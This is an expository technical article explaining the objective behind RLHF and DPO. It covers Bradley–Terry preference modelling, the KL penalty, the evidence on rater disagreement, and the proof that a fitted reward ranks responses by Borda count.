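# What RLHF and DPO optimise: the implicit objective of Bradley–Terry preference learning with a KL penalty

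## From pairwise judgements to a trained model: the two-step objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People are shown two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring function to many thousands of these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, uses the same kind of data and has the same objective, but needs only one training stage. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call RLHF the canonical approach to aligning large language models with human values, and list GPT-4 and Claude among the models trained with it.

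### Origins

The statistics are much older than language models. In 1929 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for ranking chess players from the results of their games. His model gives each player a strength, and the chance of winning depends on both players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, and it now carries their names. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes their work as a rediscovery. For decades people used the model in other fields, and Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* singles out food technology, marketing research and sport.

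The Bradley–Terry model came into use for training neural networks on human preferences in 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between short video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a score to the choices, and trained agents to maximise that score. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 choices, gathered in less than an hour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text using GPT-2, and adopted from earlier work the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT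 model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists AI alignment alongside sports analytics and psychometrics as an ordinary use of paired comparisons.

### Collecting the choices

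Each data point consists of a prompt, the response a rater preferred, and the response the rater rejected. Raters may see more than two responses at once, however. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four, since reading the prompt takes time and a longer list spreads that time over more responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, so one ranking of nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Most of the responses came from earlier versions of the model they were training.

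In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute scores rather than comparisons, and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues found the same with video clips, and this was their main reason for using comparisons.

They also ran a test in which a program, instead of a person, supplied either comparisons or the true scores. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the true scores varied widely in scale, which made them harder to predict directly. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. This test measured how well a network learns from each format, while the claim about human consistency is based on what the researchers saw when working with raters.

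A pairwise comparison records which response the rater preferred but not by how much, so a rater who finds one response slightly better produces the same data point as one who finds it enormously better.

### Step one: fitting a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model makes up for the missing magnitudes with an assumption. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

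$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88% of the time. So in this model, the strength of a preference is how consistently raters choose one response over the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

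Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average.

A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that supplies the score. Developers commonly take a copy of the language model, remove its last layer and attach one that outputs a single number. They train it on the comparisons by minimising the logistic loss:

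$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing response, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the collection. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. Minimising the average is the same as maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

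Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and seven choose the first response. The loss on their votes is lowest when the first response scores $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85 points, higher than the second, because a lead of that size predicts a 70% win rate. Real data sets rarely contain such tallies. To save money, the InstructGPT researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons and divided the work among the whole team, so the network had to learn the win rates from choices about similar prompts and responses.

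### Step two: moving the policy

From here on it is convenient to treat the language model as a policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed starting point, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The second step looks for the policy that does best on

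$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, a charge for departing from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that departure:

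$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it always gives one answer that the reference model would give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 6.9.

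The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The definition of beta varies between papers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine conflicting judgements, uses beta for the inverse of this coefficient, so a larger beta means more movement.

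Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves too far from that text will find responses whose high scores don't reflect human preferences. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In Ziegler and colleagues' story-writing task, people judged continuations only on style, meaning whether they were happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model therefore helps define the task as well as serving as a safeguard, since the reward doesn't cover some of what the finished model does well.

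Text is a sequence of discrete choices, so developers cannot optimise this objective by ordinary gradient descent through the sampled words. They use reinforcement learning instead, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that score well after the KL penalty. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the standard objective, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. They did so because RLHF alone had lowered performance on several standard language tests, and the added term restored it better than raising beta did.

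### DPO: one loss instead of two steps

DPO dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. Write $\rho(x,y) = \pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how many times more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The DPO loss, averaged over the same collection of comparisons, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

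This is the logistic loss of step one with the reward written as a log-probability ratio, $\beta\log\rho(x,y)$. Fitting this "implicit reward" to the comparisons therefore also fits the policy, which combines the two steps into one.

The substitution works because the best policy for the KL-regularised objective has a known formula, which Rafailov and colleagues solved for the reward. The formula contains a term that depends only on the prompt and is very hard to compute, but the term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty; according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through the reference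 model in the loss. In theory DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but they can produce different policies when data or network capacity is limited.

### A reward that nobody has observed

All these formulas contain a reward $r$ that nobody has observed. The data consist only of choices made by particular people. Christiano and colleagues introduced the reward as a latent factor that explains people's choices, and Rafailov and colleagues wrote of a latent reward "which we do not have access to".

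If the raters all valued responses alike and differed only through slips of attention, the procedure would estimate their common reward and then maximise it, subject to the KL penalty. But the contractors who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and carelessness may not fully explain the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their data reflected the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, as well as the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who sent the prompts. They added that where raters disagree, training toward the average rater may be the wrong goal.

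The seven-to-three vote could mean that each of the ten raters is torn and would choose the first response 70% of the time, or that seven always choose it and three never would. The votes are the same, so the logistic loss gives the same lead of 0.85 points in both cases. That lead describes every rater if all ten are torn, but if they are divided it describes none of them, because each has a firm preference. Fitting the scores then settles a disagreement, under ideal conditions by a rule close to the Borda count from voting theory, although Halpern and colleagues describe standard practice as treating such conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth.

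"Maximise" can mean several things here, and they are easy to confuse. The stated objective is the pair of formulas above, with whatever reward model the developers have fitted. It does not specify how that reward relates to the raters.

The idealised optimum is the policy that would result without any practical limits. Comparisons are unlimited, so the share of people who prefer any response to any other is known exactly. Each response can take whatever score fits best, independently of the rest, and the policy can be any probability distribution. Halpern and colleagues adopt this setting because it isolates how the method combines people's judgements. It allows exact theorems, but they describe a model that nobody has trained.

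A finite training run falls short of the optimum. The comparisons are sparse, the network has to estimate scores for responses no rater has judged, and optimisation stops when the budget runs out. In early experiments by Christiano and colleagues, when comparisons were collected only at the start of training, the fitted score captured only part of the true one. On Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long rallies.

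Ziegler and colleagues measured the optimiser's shortfall separately. They replaced the human raters with a known reward, an automatic measure of how positive a text sounds, so they could estimate the best achievable score at a given KL divergence and compare it with PPO's score. A significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of it. Estimating the optimum was impractical at larger divergences, so they made no comparison there.

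## The assumption that all raters share one reward

A fitted score describes the raters only if they choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The early RLHF papers adopted the model without stating its assumptions. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) works them out, starting from one rater who judges one pair.

### What the model assumes about raters

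Every response to a prompt has one true value, $r(x,y)$, which is the same for everybody. A rater $A$ perceives that value with a personal bias, $b(x,y,A)$, and picks the first response whenever its lead in true value exceeds the difference in bias:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) \;>\; b(x,y_1,A) - b(x,y_2,A)$$

The difference in bias varies from one judgement to the next and follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. The probability that this difference is below a lead of $t$ points is $\sigma(t)$, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives the Thurstone model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

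The bias term has to account for every difference between raters, and the biases in different judgements must be independent. A rater who consistently favours short answers violates independence, because a bias toward brevity on one pair predicts the same bias on the next. Halpern and colleagues describe the raters in this model as interchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference who judges which pair.

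The model also makes preferences transitive, because scores are numbers. If a scores above b and b above c, then a scores above c. The model also fixes the strength of that last preference, because the odds multiply. If a beats b at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time, and b beats c at the same odds, then a must beat c at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. People's choices among three or more responses can therefore contradict the model.

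### What the comparisons determine

If the assumptions hold, rearranging the formula gives the difference between two scores:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference, which we can estimate by counting votes. To determine the reward gap between two responses, the comparisons must link them, either directly or through other responses. If raters compare a with b and c with d, but never compare responses across the two pairs, the votes don't determine the gap between a and c. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) proves that the best-fitting scores are unique up to a constant if the comparisons link all the items and no win rate is too close to 0 or 1.

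Preference datasets for language models contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but in reward modelling a response typically appears in only one, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In the data they cite, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. The reward network has to make up for the missing comparisons by giving similar text similar scores.

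Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine two things. One is the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't mean the first response is better. This is harmless in step two, where the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given. But the zero point can also differ between groups of raters, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether one group is better served overall than another.

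The other is the scale. Suppose a rater has utilities $u$ and follows them with consistency $\eta$ (eta), so that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)]\big)$$

The fitted score is then $\eta u$, and the comparisons determine only this product. A score difference of 2 could come from a utility gap of 2 with $\eta = 1$, or from a gap of 0.5 with $\eta = 4$. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the share of wrong labels falls from 38% to 5% as $\eta$ (which they call beta) rises from 0.5 to 10.

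The scale matters because beta, the KL coefficient, sets how much the score must rise to justify a unit of divergence. Doubling eta doubles every score difference, which has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta. Developers who hire more careful raters without changing beta will therefore get a policy that moves further from the reference model, even if the new raters value the same things.

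### A population that no single reward describes

The assumption can fail even if every rater obeys the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the raters value response a 4 points above b and b 4 points above c, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The table shows how often each group, and the population as a whole, prefers the first response in each pair. The last column shows the best fit with a single score per response, if raters judge the three pairs equally often.

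| Pair | Raters with strong views | Indifferent raters | All raters | Best single-score fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 67.7% |
| b over c | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 67.7% |
| a over c | 99.97% | 50% | 75.0% | 81.4% |

If one shared reward had produced the two win rates of 74.1%, the odds would multiply and a would beat c 89.1% of the time, but the true figure is 75.0%. Raters with strong views already choose the better response almost every time, so doubling the gap barely changes their choices, and the indifferent half keeps the total from rising above 75%. The best-fitting single reward gets the order right, but it understates the preference between neighbours and overstates the preference between the extremes. More data would not help, because these are already the figures for unlimited votes. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that some mixtures of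 Bradley–Terry raters have no single Bradley–Terry representation.

With only two responses, a single score can always match the win rate, but as with the seven-to-three vote, very different populations can produce the same win rate. If raters choose a over b half the time, they could all be indifferent, or they could be evenly split between equally strong views. Or half could prefer a by 10 points and the rest prefer b by 100. The win rate would then still be within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50%, even though b is 45 points ahead in average utility. Minimising the logistic loss gives a and b practically equal scores in all three cases.

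Shirali and colleagues prove that, because of this ambiguity, no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking of responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons. They start with any population, add indifferent raters until the original members make up only one in $\gamma$, and multiply the original members' utilities by $\gamma$. The average utility of every response stays the same. But as $\gamma$ grows, nearly everyone is indifferent and the comparisons approach coin tosses, whatever the original ranking was.

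Knowing which judgements came from the same person helps distinguish indifferent raters from those with firm views. If raters judge the same pair twice, independently each time, indifferent raters agree with themselves half the time, while raters with firm views almost always do. Shirali and colleagues use a related idea to improve DPO. They collect a second comparison from each rater and use it to estimate how much utilities vary across the population.

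### How much real raters disagree

Preference data sets usually come with one label per pair, which hides disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recovered the individual labels behind two data sets, most of whose prompts came from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed on which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred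 the other.

Careless raters would also disagree, so these rates alone don't show that the raters held different values. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts were a likely cause in about a fifth of each sample. Factual mistakes or broken output, the category closest to rater error, appeared in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters, and their classifications agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The results make pure carelessness an unlikely explanation, but the percentages are rough.

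They also tested whether reward models' scores reflect the disagreement. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions held and the network had learned the win rates, a small gap between two scores would be a good sign that raters were split. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each data set, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and used the size of the gap to identify pairs with significant disagreement. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made little difference.

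Reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy at predicting choices. Some disagreement can therefore be predicted from the text but not from the gap between two single scores. However, this result applies to networks trained on limited data. With unlimited votes on a pair, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair alone would give both responses the same score if the votes split evenly.

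One person can also hold different rewards in different contexts. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement rates as low as about 65% on pairwise questions, and attribute much of the difficulty to missing context. If the question is why the sky is blue, a rater may prefer a technical answer for a physics student and an answer about flashlights for a five-year-old. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 cases, paired so that a change of context reverses the preferred answer. A 7-billion-parameter reward model matched 51% of the labels without the context and 87% with it. The cases are artificial, but they show how choices that look random without the context can follow a clear rule once it is known.

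*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that raters' preferences differ. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Rankings of the models varied by region. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, which explains part of this variation, but differences between people persisted when the researchers compared groups who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

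Among US participants, the most popular model won 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance, and a majority could still prefer that model in head-to-head comparisons. PRISM also overstates disagreement in everyday use because the researchers steered many conversations toward values and controversy.

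A survey before the conversations suggests that a shared reward is more plausible for factuality, fluency and helpfulness than for reflecting a rater's own values. Participants rated the importance of the first three qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

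### Testing the fit directly

The disagreement studies do not show how badly the Bradley–Terry formula fits actual win rates. Makur and Singh developed a test for the wider family of models in which the win rate depends only on the difference between two scores. The test finds the best-fitting scores, measures the distance between the predicted and observed win rates, and rejects the model if that distance is larger than chance would explain. The Thurstone model fitted human votes from Chatbot Arena when the data covered only the nine top-ranked language models, but the votes departed significantly from it when the data covered 21 or more.

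That result concerns the Gaussian counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model. The items compared are whole language models, whose win rates average over many prompts, and individual responses to one prompt rarely receive enough votes for such a test. The test detects smaller departures from the model as the number of items grows, so the rejection at 21 items does not necessarily mean that the fit gets worse.

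Another approach is to test whether relaxing the transitivity assumption improves predictions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a component to the usual score that can represent cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The combined model averaged 70.95% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, 0.85 points more than a Bradley–Terry model. On that benchmark at least, a single score does nearly as well as the richer model. The cyclic component may also pick up some transitive signal, so cycles may not account for all of the gain.

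Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and one shared ordering may not describe the models' preferences either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collected choices from open-weight models on four kinds of question, including which joke is funnier and whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. A mixture of several orderings predicted the choices better than a single ordering did.

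### Other readings of the score

A fitted score may also measure something other than the value of a response. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) studied people comparing short clips of behaviour, as in the early robot experiments. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, or how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Suppose a robot loses one point per step, and one clip shows it taking two steps toward its goal while another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people will favour the robot approaching its goal. The regret model described people's choices better in the experiments, but Knox and colleagues left tests with deep learning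 to later work.

If people do judge by regret, the fitted score measures how good each action is compared with the best alternative, and a developer who treats it as reward is optimising the wrong quantity. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), judging by regret and judging by reward are equivalent if both stretches of behaviour start from the same state and run to the end of the task, and if chance plays no part in how actions change the state. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions, so the distinction doesn't matter for single questions. It can matter in longer conversations, where the user's next message is uncertain and raters judge a turn before the conversation is over.

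Vincent Dumoulin and colleagues proposed a different reading in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023). Suppose the raters' taste is a probability distribution $p$ over responses, and they choose between two responses in proportion to their probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_1 \mid x) + p(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \log p$ plus a constant. A lead of 2 points means that a response is about 7.4 times as probable under the raters' distribution, but it doesn't measure how much more anyone would benefit from that response. On this reading, it would be natural to train a policy to match the distribution, whereas maximising the score concentrates the policy on the most probable response. Mixed populations are still a problem under the density reading, because the pooled choices of two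 groups with different distributions generally fit no single $p$. Shirali and colleagues cite the paper in support of this point.

### Whether the order of scores is enough

Sun and colleagues offer a defence that would make many of these problems unimportant. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because developers use it to find good ones. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would therefore do. The logistic curve would also be optional, because raters need only be more likely to choose correctly when the gap in true reward between two responses is larger.

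They tested this by training ordinary classifiers to predict from a response alone whether it wins, and using the output as a score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, they used the classifiers and Bradley–Terry models to choose the best of 500 sampled responses. The classifiers generally chose better responses, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

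Picking the best of 500 responses uses only the order of their scores, while the KL-regularised objective also uses their size. Suppose that half of the reference model's responses score 0 and half score 1, and beta is 1. Dropping the worse half completely raises the average score by 0.5 but incurs a KL penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so it is worse than leaving the policy unchanged. If the better half scores 2 instead, the order is the same but the gain is 1.0, so dropping the worse half is better than leaving the policy unchanged. The defence therefore holds for best-of-500 selection but only partly for RLHF and DPO, where errors in the size of the gaps between scores change how far the policy moves.

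The experiments also assumed a shared reward. They used existing reward models in place of raters and added random errors, so a true order existed by construction. Sun and colleagues define success as agreement with that order. If half of the raters rank a above b and the other half rank b above a, the raters have no common order for a reward model to recover, but fitting the scores still produces one.

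## Pooling disagreeing raters: why the fitted reward ranks by Borda count

When raters disagree, the fitted reward ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives exactly the Borda ranking.

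The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from those under comparison. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule for elections in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks $m$ candidates, giving $m-1$ points to the top candidate, $m-2$ to the next, and so on down to zero for the last. A candidate therefore gets one point for each rival the voter ranks lower. Dividing the candidate's total points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its average head-to-head win rate.

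### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They write the utility of a response $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ stands for the hidden context and varies at random from one judgement to the next. Given $z$, the rater picks the response with the higher utility and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The comparisons then reveal only an average over $z$:

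$$P(a \succ b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

They give four sources of hidden context. The most obvious is that different people judge different pairs, so $z$ is the rater's identity. Developers also combine comparisons made under different instructions. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, for example, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts doesn't receive the instruction as input. Raters may also know facts that nobody recorded, such as the date of the comparison. Finally, people make mistakes, in which case $z$ is a random error added to the rater's estimate of each response, as in the Thurstone model.

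This definition treats a lapse of attention and a deeply held conviction the same way, because both affect the reward model only through the win rates. The Borda theorem holds whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters or from a format that forces people to choose when they have no clear preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses the separate question of when comparison data can distinguish these two sources.

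### Proving the theorem

Take one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and suppose that raters judge every pair equally often. With unlimited votes, the logistic loss from step one of RLHF becomes, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} P(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

where the sum includes each pair in both orders. Now change the score of one response, $a$, and leave the others alone. The slope of $-\log\sigma(t)$ is $\sigma(t)-1$, so the two terms for the pair $a$ and $b$ contribute

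$$P(a \succ b)\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - 1\big] + P(b \succ a)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) \;=\; \sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - P(a \succ b)$$

to the derivative. The simplification works because the two shares add up to 1. What remains is the win rate that the model predicts for $a$ over $b$, minus the win rate that the raters produced. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, so for each response $a$

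$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Dividing both sides by the number of other responses shows that each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate. The model can mispredict every pair, but the errors for any one response sum to zero. The loss is convex, meaning that it is flat only at its minimum, so any scores that satisfy these equations minimise it.

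The last step goes from matching averages to a ranking. Add one half to both sides, as if each response also met itself and tied. The left-hand side is then $f(r(a))$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - r(c)\big)$$

and the sum runs over all the responses, including $a$. This function is the same for every response, and it rises steadily with $t$ because each of its terms does. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score, and vice versa. That proves the theorem.

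The proof does not assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, although Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that covers the same connection for DPO, lists a correct Bradley–Terry model among the conditions. With that condition, the result would be of little use, because a population with real disagreements usually violates the model. The proof does require each response to have its own freely chosen score and every pair to count equally, because the ranking can change if some responses appear in comparisons more often than others. It also requires one population to judge all the pairs. *Aggregation* notes that otherwise the Borda count depends on which raters judged which pairs.

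The fitted scores are not always finite. If every rater preferred one response to all the others, the loss would keep falling as that response's score rose, and it would have no minimum. In Lester Ford's 1957 formulation, quoted in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the scores are finite if, however we divide the items into two sets, some item in the second set has beaten some item in the first at least once. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on the squared scores. The penalised loss always has exactly one minimum, and its scores still rank the responses by Borda count.

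### An example with three responses

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The table compares the raters' choices with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model.

| Pair | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

Averaged over the other two responses, the win rates are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for X and 1.55 for Y, with Z fixed at 0. The model's prediction for each row of the table is off by about 18 percentage points, but its average win rate for each response matches the observed average exactly. For X, the predicted win rate is about 18 points too low against Y and about 18 points too high against Z, so the errors cancel.

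The model predicts that Y beats X 58% of the time, although 60% of the raters prefer X. X is also most raters' first choice and the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to every other. Y, which nobody ranks last, gets the highest reward because the minority put it two places above X, with Z in between, while the majority put X only one place above Y. Weighted by the share of raters, the minority's gap is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the majority's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. With these two rankings, X would need the support of more than two thirds of the raters to get the highest reward.

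Y's score stays finite even though no rater prefers Z to Y. Z sometimes beats X and X sometimes beats Y, which limits how far Y's score can rise above Z's.

A quite different population would produce the same three scores. Suppose 80% of raters rank Z last, the other 20% rank it first, and 60% of all raters prefer Y to X. The average win rates for X, Y and Z are again 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so the fitted rewards are identical, even though a majority prefers X to Y in the first population and Y to X in the second. This happens because the number of wins for each item is a sufficient statistic for the Bradley–Terry model. Once we know how often each item won and how often each pair was compared, the individual results make no further difference to the scores.

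### From chess tournaments to RLHF

The proof's central equation is as old as the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, it appears in Zermelo's work on chess tournaments, where it sets each player's expected number of wins equal to the number they actually won. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model.

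Hamilton and colleagues call the equation the retrodictive criterion. They cite Jech's argument for it, which Stob summarised in 1984, that it would be strange to claim from the results alone that a team should have expected more wins than it got. They also point out that this argument ignores the role of luck when teams play only a few games.

In a round-robin tournament, where everybody plays everybody else equally often, ranking by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking by number of wins. In a 1983 article, Stephen Goddard objected to ranking by wins. In reply, *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* described a general class of competition models that all produce that ranking.

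The Borda count can also be described as a round-robin tournament among candidates in which the voters decide each match. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) studied this connection in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, and Halpern and colleagues credit them with the statement of the theorem closest to the modern one. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem to RLHF, and cite similar results from 2014 by Rajkumar and Agarwal that did not deal with hidden context. Their contribution lies more in the application than in the mathematics, since the votes come from people who disagree and the winner is the behaviour that developers train into a language model.

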